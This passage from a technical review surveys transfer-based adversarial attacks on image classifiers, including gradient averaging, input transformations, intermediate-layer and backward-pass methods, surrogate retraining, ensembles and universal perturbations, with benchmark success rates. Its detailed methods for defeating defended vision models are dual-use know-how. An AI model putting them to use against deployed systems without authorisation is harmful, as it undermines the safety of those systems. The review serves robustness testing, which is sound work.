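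### Whether flatness is what helps

The ranking of attacks supports the idea that flatness helps transfer. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MEF and PGN, which both seek flat regions of the loss, have the highest average success rates of the gradient-based attacks, at 77.5% and 70.6%.

There is also a theoretical argument, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. Let pᵢ be the point near the image where victim i's loss peaks, and let Hᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives there. Close to the peak:

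lossᵢ(x) ≈ lossᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

The second term is negative, and it is close to zero if the peak is flat or x is near it. The paper finds that the peak's flatness and its distance from x both correlate strongly with transfer, so flatness is only part of the explanation. The curvature that matters is the victim's, but an attacker can measure only the surrogate's.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes regions that look flat but are sharp, and attributes them to the surrogate's unstable training and to places where the loss function saturates. Attacks that settle in these regions overfit the surrogate.

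Three attacks in the benchmark help separate the effect of flatness from that of averaging. GNP penalises the size of the gradient without averaging over random neighbours, and scores 43.6%. GRA averages over neighbours without that penalty, and scores 67.9%. PGN does both and scores 70.6%. The penalty therefore seems to add little once the attacker averages, although the comparison isn't clean, because GRA also takes smaller steps when a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign. MEF also suggests this, since Qiu and colleagues give the standard deviation a weight of about 0.0006 on the 0–1 pixel scale, and the pseudocode for MEF in Tao and colleagues' paper has no such term.

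Flatness is still relevant, because averaging gradients favours broad maxima even without a penalty. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so an attacker who follows it climbs a smoothed version of the loss in which narrow peaks have disappeared. The evidence suggests that adversarial examples in broad regions of high loss transfer better, but gives little reason to think low curvature at the final image matters in itself.

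Sampling a neighbourhood lowers the attack's success rate on the surrogate only slightly. PGN and MEF still fool ResNet-50 on about 99% of images, although *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation* (2025) objects that such sampling weakens the attack.

### Altering the image before computing the gradient

A second family of attacks transforms the image before the surrogate sees it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes them all in one form:

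maximise the average of loss(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T

Applying a transformation T to the input of the surrogate f gives a different classifier, f(T(·)), with the same weights. If T leaves the object recognisable, the new classifier still labels most photographs correctly but makes somewhat different mistakes. Averaging over transformations can therefore substitute for averaging over models, without the need to train more of them. Backpropagation carries each gradient back through T to the original pixels.

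DIM is another name for DI, the 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads the image. In one step the surrogate might receive the photograph at 200 by 200 pixels near the top left of a black frame, and in the next at 215 by 215 near the bottom. Each step therefore attacks a slightly different network, one suited to objects of another size and position. DIM uses one altered copy per step, so it needs no more gradient computations than momentum alone. It raises the benchmark average from 38.3% to 49.6%.

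SIM multiplies all the pixel values by several factors, such as 1, ½ and ¼, and averages the gradients of the copies. Each darker copy amounts to an extra classifier that darkens the image before applying the surrogate. Admix adds a faint copy of an image from another class, so each extra classifier is the surrogate with that faint image built into its first layer. A perturbation that works only against one exact background will fail on most of these classifiers. Admix also scales the image, and it averages 56.6%, compared with 47.9% for SIM.

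TIM approximates the average gradient over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so TIM computes one and blurs it. For example, a blur might replace each of the middle three entries in the gradient row (1, −2, 4, −1, 1) with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, giving 0.25, 1.25 and 0.75. The two negative entries have become positive, so the sign step now moves all three pixels in the same direction.

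The blur is equivalent to averaging gradients over shifted images only if shifting the image leaves the gradient where it was. In a network that treated shifted images identically, the gradient would move with the image, and averaging would change nothing. TIM is probably better understood as a way to make perturbations smooth, which fits its results. Compared with momentum alone, TIM does worse on Swin (19.0% against 28.1%) but much better on DiffPure (32.3% against 13.3%), which cleans images and probably removes fine noise more easily than smooth patches. However, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that ordinary perturbations often lose their effect when moved relative to the image.

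BSR cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them, so its extra classifiers receive images with the parts of an object in the wrong places. Different networks rely on different parts of an object, and a perturbation has to damage several parts to keep working after the shuffling. BSR's success rate averages 74.0%, and is 54.3% on ViT.

A transformation can also change an image so much that the surrogate no longer recognises the object, and then the gradient has little to do with the label. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests perturbations made on ResNet-18 with five operations (cropping, rotating, shuffling, scaling and mixing) against nine other networks. For one picture of a dog, shuffling worked best in a one-step attack. In a two-step attack, cropping followed by scaling fooled six of the nine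 networks. Using a different operation at each of three steps gave the worst result of the sequences shown, so variety alone isn't enough. The paper's attack, L2T, learns during the run which operations raise the surrogate's loss most and chooses those more often. Its average success rate is 76.4%.

### OPS: sampling transformations and perturbations together

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, took the idea of averaging over models as their starting point. Each step of their attack, OPS, works as follows:

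1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw several random perturbations, the largest of which change pixels by up to 48 grey levels, and add each to a copy of the image.
3. Apply several random transformations to each copy. These include ordinary augmentations, SIM's scaling, DIM's resizing and padding, and chains of up to four of them.
4. Average all the gradients and take a momentum step.

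With five perturbations and five transformations, this takes 26 gradients per step, or 260 over ten steps. Guo and colleagues also tested ten of each, which takes 1,010 gradients over ten steps, and thirty of each, which takes 9,010.

They justify the method by defining the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses on ordinary images. All good classifiers have a low average loss, so the victims must lie close to the surrogate, and sampling the surrogate's surroundings should produce models like them. But this distance ignores which images each classifier gets wrong. Two networks with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they have no adversarial examples in common. The argument is therefore a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

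The table gives benchmark results for perturbations made on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues refer readers to their code for each attack's settings, so the gradient counts are based on the descriptions of the attacks and the settings in Qiu's and Guo's papers.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Average, 13 networks | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7% | 7.5% |
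| Momentum | 10 | 38.3% | 14.5% |
| DIM | 10 | 49.6% | 27.5% |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 52.7% | 31.9% |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6% | 50.1% |
| MEF | 200 | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 260 to 9,010 | 91.2% | 90.6% |

OPS also defeats defences that had resisted the other attacks. DiffPure mislabels 88.9% of OPS images, twice as many as for MEF. Perhaps a perturbation that works under 48 levels of random noise also works after DiffPure's cleaning. The adversarially trained network's error rate, which hardly moved under the gradient-based attacks, reaches 60.9%.

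These figures depend heavily on the surrogate. When Tao and colleagues made the perturbations on VGG-16, OPS fooled ViT on 63.7% of images, down from about 90% with ResNet-50. MEF fooled it on 31.9% and momentum on 15.6%, so the three methods ranked in the same order.

### How much survives at equal compute

Guo and colleagues' own tests on ResNet-18 allow a fairer comparison because they include OPS at several sizes. The averages here cover the seven other ordinary networks they tested: three convolutional networks and four transformers.

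| Attack | Gradients per image | ViT | Average, seven victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 28.3% | 56.8% |
| PGN | 400 | 32.5% | 62.0% |
| MEF, first version | 200 | 43.3% | 71.1% |
| OPS, five of each | 260 | 58.7% | 81.1% |
| OPS, ten of each | 1,010 | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| OPS, thirty of each | 9,010 | 76.3% | 91.3% |

With 1,010 gradients, OPS leads MEF by 17 percentage points on average and by 28 on ViT. With 260, about as many as MEF uses, it leads by 10 on average and by 15 on ViT. So a little over half of the lead remains when the two attacks do similar amounts of computation, and the rest comes from computing more gradients. Going from 1,010 gradients to 9,010 adds only 3 points to the average.

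Guo and colleagues found that the order reverses when computation is very limited. DIM then did better than OPS for the same running time, because when OPS draws only a few transformations, it often misses the resizing and padding that work best. DIM is the better choice for a tester limited to ten gradients per image.

It is harder to say how much of MEF's lead over DIM would remain if both used the same number of gradients, because MEF uses 20 times as many and neither paper tests them on equal terms. Giving DIM more steps would be a poor test, since extra steps can make transfer worse. DEM is a better comparison because it averages the gradients of several DIM-like copies at each step. Its average score in the benchmark is 68.1%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between DIM and MEF. On ViT it closes about half. This agrees with Li and colleagues' control experiments, in which most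 of the benefit of such attacks came from averaging. Averaging doesn't explain everything, though, because MEF beats PGN with half as many gradients.

### Step sizes and the sign function

All these attacks move each pixel by the sign of an averaged gradient. Tao and colleagues think that using the sign is a cause of poor transfer. Perturbations made with I-FGSM on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images when the attack took two steps, but only 15.5% when it took twenty. Adding momentum slowed this decline but did not stop it.

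They put this down to the fixed size of sign steps. The sign of a gradient entry g is g/|g|, so a sign step of size α is an ordinary gradient step of size α/|g|, which grows as g shrinks. They therefore give each pixel a multiplier d that can never increase:

dₜ = min(1/|mₜ|, dₜ₋₁), and the pixel moves by α · dₜ · mₜ

where m is the pixel's momentum and d starts at 1. Suppose m is 2, then 1, then −0.5. The multiplier falls to 0.5 at the first step and stays there, so the pixel moves by α, 0.5α and −0.25α. The sign rule would move it by α, α and −α.

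Adding this rule to momentum raised success from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16 and from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3, but only from 12.5% to 13.4% on ViT. With OPS, which already averages many gradients, the gains were mostly about one percentage point. With MEF, success on ViT fell from 65.3% to 58.7% when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but rose from 31.9% to 34.8% when it was VGG-16.

The comparison also tests the decay and a larger step size together. Tao and colleagues set α at two to four times the usual step size, a value chosen by search, but left the competing attacks at their standard settings. A larger first step pushes more pixels to the limit, and in their own tests success rose with α up to about twice the usual value, then levelled off. Separating the two effects would require running ordinary momentum with the same larger steps but without the decay.

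*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related attack, AdaMI, which divides each pixel's momentum m by the square root of a running average of m². If that average contained only the current value, the result would be m/√(m²), which is the sign of m again. Because the average also includes earlier values, the step can shrink when the momentum does.

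Both papers prove that their methods converge to the maximum if the loss is concave (shaped like a dome). In the 2026 paper, the error remaining after T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T. These proofs are weak evidence about transfer, because a deep network's loss isn't concave in general, the attacks take only ten steps, and the maximum is the surrogate's. Reaching it more reliably could just as well mean overfitting to the surrogate. Decaying steps are worth trying with plain momentum because they need no extra gradients. With MEF, whether they help depends on the surrogate and the victim.

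## Raising transfer by changing the loss or the surrogate model

The attacks in the last section all raise the cross-entropy loss of an unmodified surrogate. An attacker can also change the loss, by targeting the network's inner layers instead of its output, or change the surrogate, by altering how gradients flow back through it, retraining it, or using several networks at once.

### Aiming at an inner layer

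Each layer inside a network outputs a list of numbers called features. In early layers they respond to patterns such as edges and textures, and in later layers to parts of objects. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that networks trained for the same task learn many of the same object features, but that each network also picks up patterns of its own. The final scores depend on both. An attack on the scores can therefore fool the surrogate by disturbing patterns that only the surrogate uses, and the perturbation then fails on other networks.

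*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to target a network's intermediate features. The perturbation budget limits only how much the pixels change, so two perturbations of equal size can disturb a middle layer by very different amounts. An attacker can therefore disturb that layer more without making the perturbation more visible.

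Their intermediate-level attack (ILA) improves an existing adversarial example. Write F(x) for the output of the chosen layer:

1. Run an ordinary attack, such as I-FGSM, to get an altered image x′.
2. Record how it changed the features: d′ = F(x′) − F(x).
3. Start again from the original image and search for an x″ whose feature change, d″ = F(x″) − F(x), has the largest dot product with d′.

The first attack only supplies a direction, d′. If d′ is (3, 4), a feature change equal to d′ has a dot product of 25 with d′. A feature change of (9, 5) has a dot product of 47, because it is about twice as long, even though it points 24 degrees away from d′.

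On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.015 and tested them on three other networks. Those networks' average accuracy was 49.6% after 20 steps of I-FGSM and 30.3% after ten steps of I-FGSM and ten of ILA, so the better transfer didn't come from taking more steps.

ILA's performance depends on which layer it uses. Huang and colleagues compared I-FGSM's direction with that of a perturbation that fooled four networks at once, and found that the angle between the two shrank in later layers, which makes the guide more reliable there. But ILA got worse again near the output. They attribute this to the last layer's decision boundary, which is exactly flat in the surrogate but probably curved for other networks when viewed in the same features. To check this, they added three layers near the end of ResNet-18. ILA's performance fell less in the late layers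 when the added layers were nonlinear, as their explanation predicts.

An attacker can choose the layer for ILA without access to any victim model. Huang and colleagues measured how much ILA enlarged the feature change at each layer and chose the latest layer where this enlargement peaked. With I-FGSM as the first attack, this method picked the best layer for three of four surrogates. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, the chosen layer was at most 1.3 percentage points worse than the best one.

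One weakness of ILA is that the final feature change inevitably drifts from the guide. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two stages with a single search favouring feature changes that are both large and harmful. Its attack, ILPD, averages 63.3% in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

### Suppressing the features that matter

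The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) from the 2021 paper doesn't need a first attack. It works out which features support the correct label, then weakens them:

1. Make several copies of the original image, with random pixels blacked out in each.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features at a middle layer.
3. Average these gradients and rescale the result, which gives one weight wₖ per feature.
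4. Use momentum steps to minimise w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where fₖ is the value of feature k on the altered image.

Minimising this sum lowers features with positive weights, which support the true label, and raises those with negative weights. Averaging the gradients is meant to remove effects specific to the surrogate. Suppose one feature has gradients of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 on four masked copies, and another has 1.2, −1.0, −0.9 and 0.8. On any single copy, the two features look about equally important. Their average gradients are 0.9 and 0.03, so the second feature has little effect on the attack.

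In the 2021 tests, Wang and colleagues made perturbations on Inception-v3 and tried them on six other networks. Momentum alone fooled those networks on 36.7% of images on average, DIM on 49.2% and FIA on 74.0%. An older attack that pushes the features away from their original values in any direction reached 43.9%. Choosing which features to attack therefore seems to matter much more than simply attacking features.

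FIA does far worse in the 2026 benchmark, where its reported average is 38.6%, against 38.3% for momentum alone. (FIA's 13 individual scores average 41.0%, but the gain is small either way.) It beats momentum by 13 points on VGG-16 and loses to it by 2 on ViT. The benchmark's surrogate is ResNet-50, which the 2021 tests didn't use, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because FIA did very well with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The choice of layer may be part of it, since ILA is so sensitive to that choice.

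Later attacks in the same family do much better. RPA keeps FIA's approach but masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels, and that alone takes the average to 59.5%. BFA reaches 71.6%. It makes two changes to FIA:

- It computes the weights on the partly altered images that an iterative attack passes through, instead of on masked copies of the original. The aim is to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those that other networks use.
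- It changes the loss so that features that support the label and features that oppose it count separately.

The benchmark doesn't show how much each change contributes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, give an argument that might explain part of the gain. FIA's weights stay fixed during the attack, so its loss is a linear function of the features and always pushes them in the same direction. Any number of pixel updates therefore amounts to roughly one step in feature space. P2FA instead changes the features directly, several times, and then looks for pixels that produce them. It averages 69.3%. BFA's weights come from several points along an attack, so it may avoid the same problem.

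Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, think FIA-style weights emphasize object-level features too much. They also mix the image's frequencies when computing the weights, so that textures and edges count for more, and they report better transfer on ImageNet.

### Altering the backward pass

Another group of attacks keeps the usual loss but deliberately computes a wrong gradient. These attacks change only the backward pass, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same.

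ResNets consist of residual blocks. Each block adds its input to the output of a small group of layers, the residual module:

z_next = z + W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ z)

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The plain z is the skip connection, which carries the input past the module. ReLU's derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. If M is a diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros, and I is the identity matrix, the three ways of computing the block's derivative are:

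Ordinary backpropagation: I + W₁ M W₂

Skip gradient method: I + γ · W₁ M W₂

Linear backpropagation: I + α · W₁ W₂

*Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the skip gradient method (SGM), which multiplies the gradient passing through each residual module by a factor γ between 0 and 1. These reductions compound, so with γ = 0.5 the gradient along a path through three residual modules is scaled to an eighth, while the gradient along a path of only skip connections is unchanged.

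The idea came from an experiment on ResNet-18, in which Wu and colleagues let the gradient bypass the last two residual modules completely and success against VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. With γ = 0.5 and ten steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, success against Inception-v3 rose from 22.8% to 36.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections. SGM adds no computation, but it works only on surrogates with skip connections.

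Linear backpropagation (LinBP) removes M, so the gradient flows back as if the ReLU weren't there. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that transfer comes from the linear behaviour of networks. They first deleted the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.03, I-FGSM examples made on this network fooled a wide ResNet on 76.7% of images, up from 64.3%. FGSM examples transferred less well, probably because the deletion had also damaged the network's accuracy. After some retraining, both attacks improved, and I-FGSM reached 91.4%.

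LinBP gets the same benefit without retraining. It reached 91.6% on the wide ResNet. On five victims, it raised the average from 51.5% to 78.4%, compared with 73.5% for ILA. In a residual network, removing M makes the module's share of the gradient too large, so LinBP scales that share back to its original size with the factor α = ‖W₁ M W₂‖ / ‖W₁ W₂‖.

SGM and LinBP have almost the same average in the 2026 benchmark, at 46.5% and 46.6%. LinBP does better on VGG-16 (87.7% against 73.2%), while SGM does better on the transformer PiT (33.5% against 22.7%). A later attack, BPA, averages 66.5%. LinBP ignores ReLU's derivative, but BPA replaces it with the derivative of a similar, smooth function. BPA does something similar for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

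### Retraining the surrogate

Most networks that people download were trained to be as accurate as possible, but stopping training earlier can make a network a better surrogate. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that attacks crafted on networks whose training stopped early beat momentum combined with ILA by seven to ten percentage points. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues retrained their VGG-19 without ReLUs, transfer peaked after about 80 passes through the data and then declined.

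The strongest retraining method in the benchmark is DRA, a distribution-based attack from 2022. It fine-tunes the surrogate with an extra penalty on its input gradients. A classifier's input gradient shows which pixel changes lower the probability it assigns to a label. The penalty pushes this gradient towards the direction in which images of that class become rarer in the data. Following the gradient should then make the image less typical of its class, which should affect other classifiers too.

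DRA averages 86.4%, higher than every attack in the previous section except OPS. It stands out most on the defended models. The adversarially trained network mislabels 70.8% of DRA's images, compared with less than 50% under every gradient-based attack. Randomised smoothing mislabels 85.7%, compared with 27.4% under momentum. Ordinary errors can't account for increases this large. However, a budget of 16/255 allows large perturbations, so a test of DRA at 4/255 would be useful.

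OPS computes hundreds or thousands of gradients for every image. DRA instead fine-tunes the surrogate once and can then use ordinary momentum steps, which take ten gradients per image. This makes DRA more attractive for testing many images than for testing a few.

Adversarial weight tuning (AWT), from 2025, adjusts the surrogate's weights using the adversarial examples. This is meant to make the network smoother and to reach flat maxima of the loss, which the previous section's attacks looked for by sampling around the image. AWT averages 74.4%. On DiffPure it reaches 49.2%, compared with 44.3% for MEF. Model alignment, which fine-tunes the surrogate to agree with a separately trained network, averages 66.1%.

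### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training also makes a better surrogate, at least when the perturbation budget is small. In the basic experiment, researchers train some networks adversarially with a small budget and others normally, make adversarial examples on both, and compare how often each set fools other models. The examples from the slightly robust networks transfer better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) investigates why, partly by examining how well the surrogate's gradients align with the victim's.

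More heavily defended surrogates can also work very well. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues report that plain PGD from an adversarially trained Swin succeeded 78.5% of the time on average across four target networks, with rates from 68.0% to 95.6%. Their best attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 71.9%. A tester can therefore do better by running the simplest iterative attack on a downloaded robust Swin than by running a sophisticated attack on a standard surrogate.

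The most robust surrogate isn't necessarily the best one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, chose one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking, and ran nine attacks from each surrogate against all the other models. For each attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. With only about ten surrogates, though, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. We also can't infer much about slightly robust surrogates from it, because every surrogate and victim had a serious defence.

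### Attacking several surrogates at once

A perturbation that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. With K surrogates, there are three simple ways to combine them. Let pₖ be the probability that surrogate k gives to the true class:

- Average the probabilities, and maximise −log((p₁ + … + p_K)/K).
- Average the logits, apply softmax to the result, and maximise the cross-entropy.
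- Average the losses, and maximise (−log p₁ − … − log p_K)/K.

Liu and colleagues used the first in their 2016 study, and Dong and colleagues added the other two.

Averaging the surrogates' losses, probabilities or logits has different effects when some surrogates are harder to fool than others. Suppose one surrogate still gives the true class a probability of 0.9 while another has already dropped to 0.01. Averaging the losses pushes about ten times as hard on the second surrogate's true logit as on the first's, because cross-entropy has a small gradient when a network is confident and right. Most of the effort therefore goes into the network that is already wrong. Averaging the probabilities pushes about nine times as hard on the first surrogate's true logit as on the second's, and averaging the logits pushes equally on both.

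The benchmark's plain ensemble attack uses ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, and its average success rate is 66.8%. This average includes the four surrogates themselves, which the attack fools nearly every time. On the nine other networks it averages 52.2%, still well above the 27.7% for the momentum attack with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

Several methods try to improve on equal weighting by reducing disagreements between the surrogates' gradients. In results reported by Wang and colleagues, AdaEA scores 67.1%, 0.3 points above the equally weighted ensemble, while SVRE (66.2%), SMER (65.3%) and CWA (59.7%) all score below it. These results hardly support their conclusion that such methods outperform equal weighting.

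### Many surrogates from one network

Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so some attacks generate variants of a single one. LGV, from 2022, keeps training an already trained network with a high learning rate, which moves the weights around the region where they had settled. The attacker saves copies along the way and attacks them one after another in random order. LGV averages 58.8%.

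MBA, from 2023, treats the surrogate's weights as uncertain. A single fine-tuning run approximates the posterior, which is the probability distribution over possible weights given the training data. The attacker then samples networks from this approximation and maximises their average loss. MBA averages 74.1%, the best of the ensemble attacks in the benchmark.

The table shows each attack's average success on the four transformers and, separately, on the five defended models. It omits the four convolutional networks because the ensemble attacks may use them as surrogates.

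| Attack | Benchmark average | Four transformers | Five defended models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | 38.3% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| FIA | 38.6% | 24.7% | 31.8% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| LinBP | 46.6% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| AWT | 74.4% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Plain ensemble | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
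| MBA | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

The plain ensemble drops the most when its own surrogates are excluded from the comparison. BFA, using only ResNet-50, beats it by 19 points on the transformers, so a better attack on one ordinary convolutional network is evidently more useful than a plain ensemble of four.

### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Four is a small ensemble. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 surrogates of many designs and drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 of them. The seven victims were Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, none of which were in the pool. The success rate followed a simple formula, where T is the number of surrogates:

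success rate = α · log T + C

Every doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from one surrogate to two adds five points, going from 32 to 64 adds another five, but requires 32 more networks. The slope α depended on the victim's architecture. The formula must fail for large enough ensembles, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

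Most of these experiments used targeted attacks on 100 images, with a budget of 8/255. Going from one surrogate to the full pool raised success by more than 30 points on DiffPure, more than 20 on adversarially trained networks, and more than 70 on HGD. Only one experiment, on three victims, tested untargeted attacks, and success again grew linearly with log T. Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 for it because success quickly reached 100% at larger budgets. A very large ensemble is therefore probably unnecessary for an untargeted attack at 16/255.

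The way the attacker combines the gradients matters more in a large ensemble. With ordinary momentum, success rose more slowly as surrogates were added. Liu and colleagues found that the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled out, leaving an average close to zero. They avoided this with CWA, which favours directions that the surrogates agree on. A small average shouldn't by itself stall a sign-based attack, which ignores the gradient's size, so the problem may be more the direction of the remaining gradient. CWA may have scored poorly in the benchmark because its advantage only appears with many more than four surrogates.

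Liu and colleagues also prove that if the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population as the victims, the loss of the ensemble's best perturbation approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/T. They acknowledge that public ImageNet networks aren't independent draws and that the theorem isn't directly related to the logarithmic formula. The formula fits the data well, but the theory doesn't predict it.

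### Choosing a surrogate

If the tester knows the victim's design, the obvious surrogate is a model of the same kind. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) reports that transfer degrades significantly between convolutional networks, transformers and MLPs (networks built from fully connected layers).

Attacks lose more success going from convolutional networks to transformers than the other way. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM fools the three other convolutional networks in the benchmark on 64.9% of images, but PiT, Visformer and Swin on only 38.8%. PNAPA, a roughly comparable attack for transformers, ignores the gradient through the attention branch and perturbs random patches. With ViT as the surrogate, it fools the four convolutional networks on 58.3% of images and the same three transformers on 59.6%. The strongest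 ViT attack, LL2S, randomly thins out and rearranges the surrogate's attention, among other changes. Its success rates are similarly even, at 84.3% and 85.8%.

So a transformer looks like the safer single surrogate when the victim's design is unknown. The comparison isn't perfect, because SGM and PNAPA are different attacks and the benchmark has no result for a plain momentum attack with ViT as the surrogate. If the victim is known to be an older convolutional network, a convolutional surrogate is still hard to beat. BPA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fools VGG-16 on 96.9% of images.

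If the tester can use several surrogates, it makes sense to include both convolutional networks and transformers. The benchmark's ensemble contains no transformer, and it does worse on PiT, Visformer and Swin than LL2S does from ViT alone. Ordinary surrogates are a poor choice against a defended victim, so the tester should at least try DRA or an adversarially trained network. Repeating the test with different surrogates is also worthwhile, because Liu and colleagues found that the success rate of small ensembles varied a great deal depending on which networks they happened to draw.

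## Universal perturbations and trained generators

The attacks in the earlier sections compute new gradients for every image. An attacker can instead do nearly all the computation in advance, either by finding a single perturbation that fools a network on most images or by training a second network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in one pass.

### One perturbation for most images

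Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed perturbation v that stays within the budget and changes the label of most photographs. Their search works as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v already has a different label from x, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes x + v across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
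4. Project v back to within the budget.
5. After each pass through the images, count how many change label when v is added. Stop if the share has reached a chosen target, and make another pass if not.

The share in step 5 is the fooling rate. It differs slightly from the attack success rate because it also counts images the network had already mislabelled, even if the new label is right.

The loop isn't guaranteed to reach its target, since a change that suits one image can undo the effect on another. But with 10,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations that fooled six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. The rates on the 10,000 images used in the search were at most two percentage points higher. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of new images.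 According to *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), a later method needed only 64 images.

Random noise changes far fewer predicted labels than a universal perturbation of the same size. On CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, random noise with an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale (about five grey levels per pixel value) changed 10% of the labels, while a universal perturbation of that norm changed 85%.

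Universal perturbations also transfer. The table shows fooling rates for four of the six networks.

| Made on | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16 | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% |

These rates are surprisingly high for such a crude method. With a budget of 10/255, the universal perturbation from ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 47.0% of images. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM from ResNet-50 reaches 36.5% with a larger budget of 16/255. The comparison is rough, because the surrogates and measures differ and noise alone would cause some of the label changes. Still, it suggests that a perturbation fitted to thousands of images overfits the surrogate less than one fitted to a single image.

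A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and repeated the search on GoogLeNet, they got five perturbations that were nearly at right angles to one another. This makes it hard to train a network to resist them. After five extra passes of training on images with universal perturbations added, a new one still fooled the VGG-F network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds didn't help.

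Most fooled images end up with one of a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

### How a generator learns

A universal perturbation ignores the image it alters. A generator can adapt the perturbation to the image, and the attacker trains it much like any other network:

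1. Feed a batch of training images to the generator G, whose weights are θ.
2. Make its output fit the budget, add it to each image, and clip the result to the valid pixel range. This gives the altered image x′.
3. Pass x′ through the surrogate and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the surrogate to x′, and from there into the generator. Update θ to raise the loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

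In symbols, with P for the operation that enforces the budget:

maximise the average of loss(x + P(G(x)), y) over the training images, by changing θ

The surrogate's weights stay frozen during training. Otherwise, training could raise the loss just by ruining the surrogate, and the perturbations would be useless against any other network. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate.

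By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator's weights is Jᵀ · ∇loss(x′, y), where J contains the derivatives of the altered image x′ with respect to those weights and ∇loss(x′, y) is the input gradient. PGD uses the input gradient to change the pixels of one image, while generator training uses it to adjust weights that all images share. The rest of the training set therefore does little to reinforce a pattern that works only because of how the surrogate behaves near one photograph.

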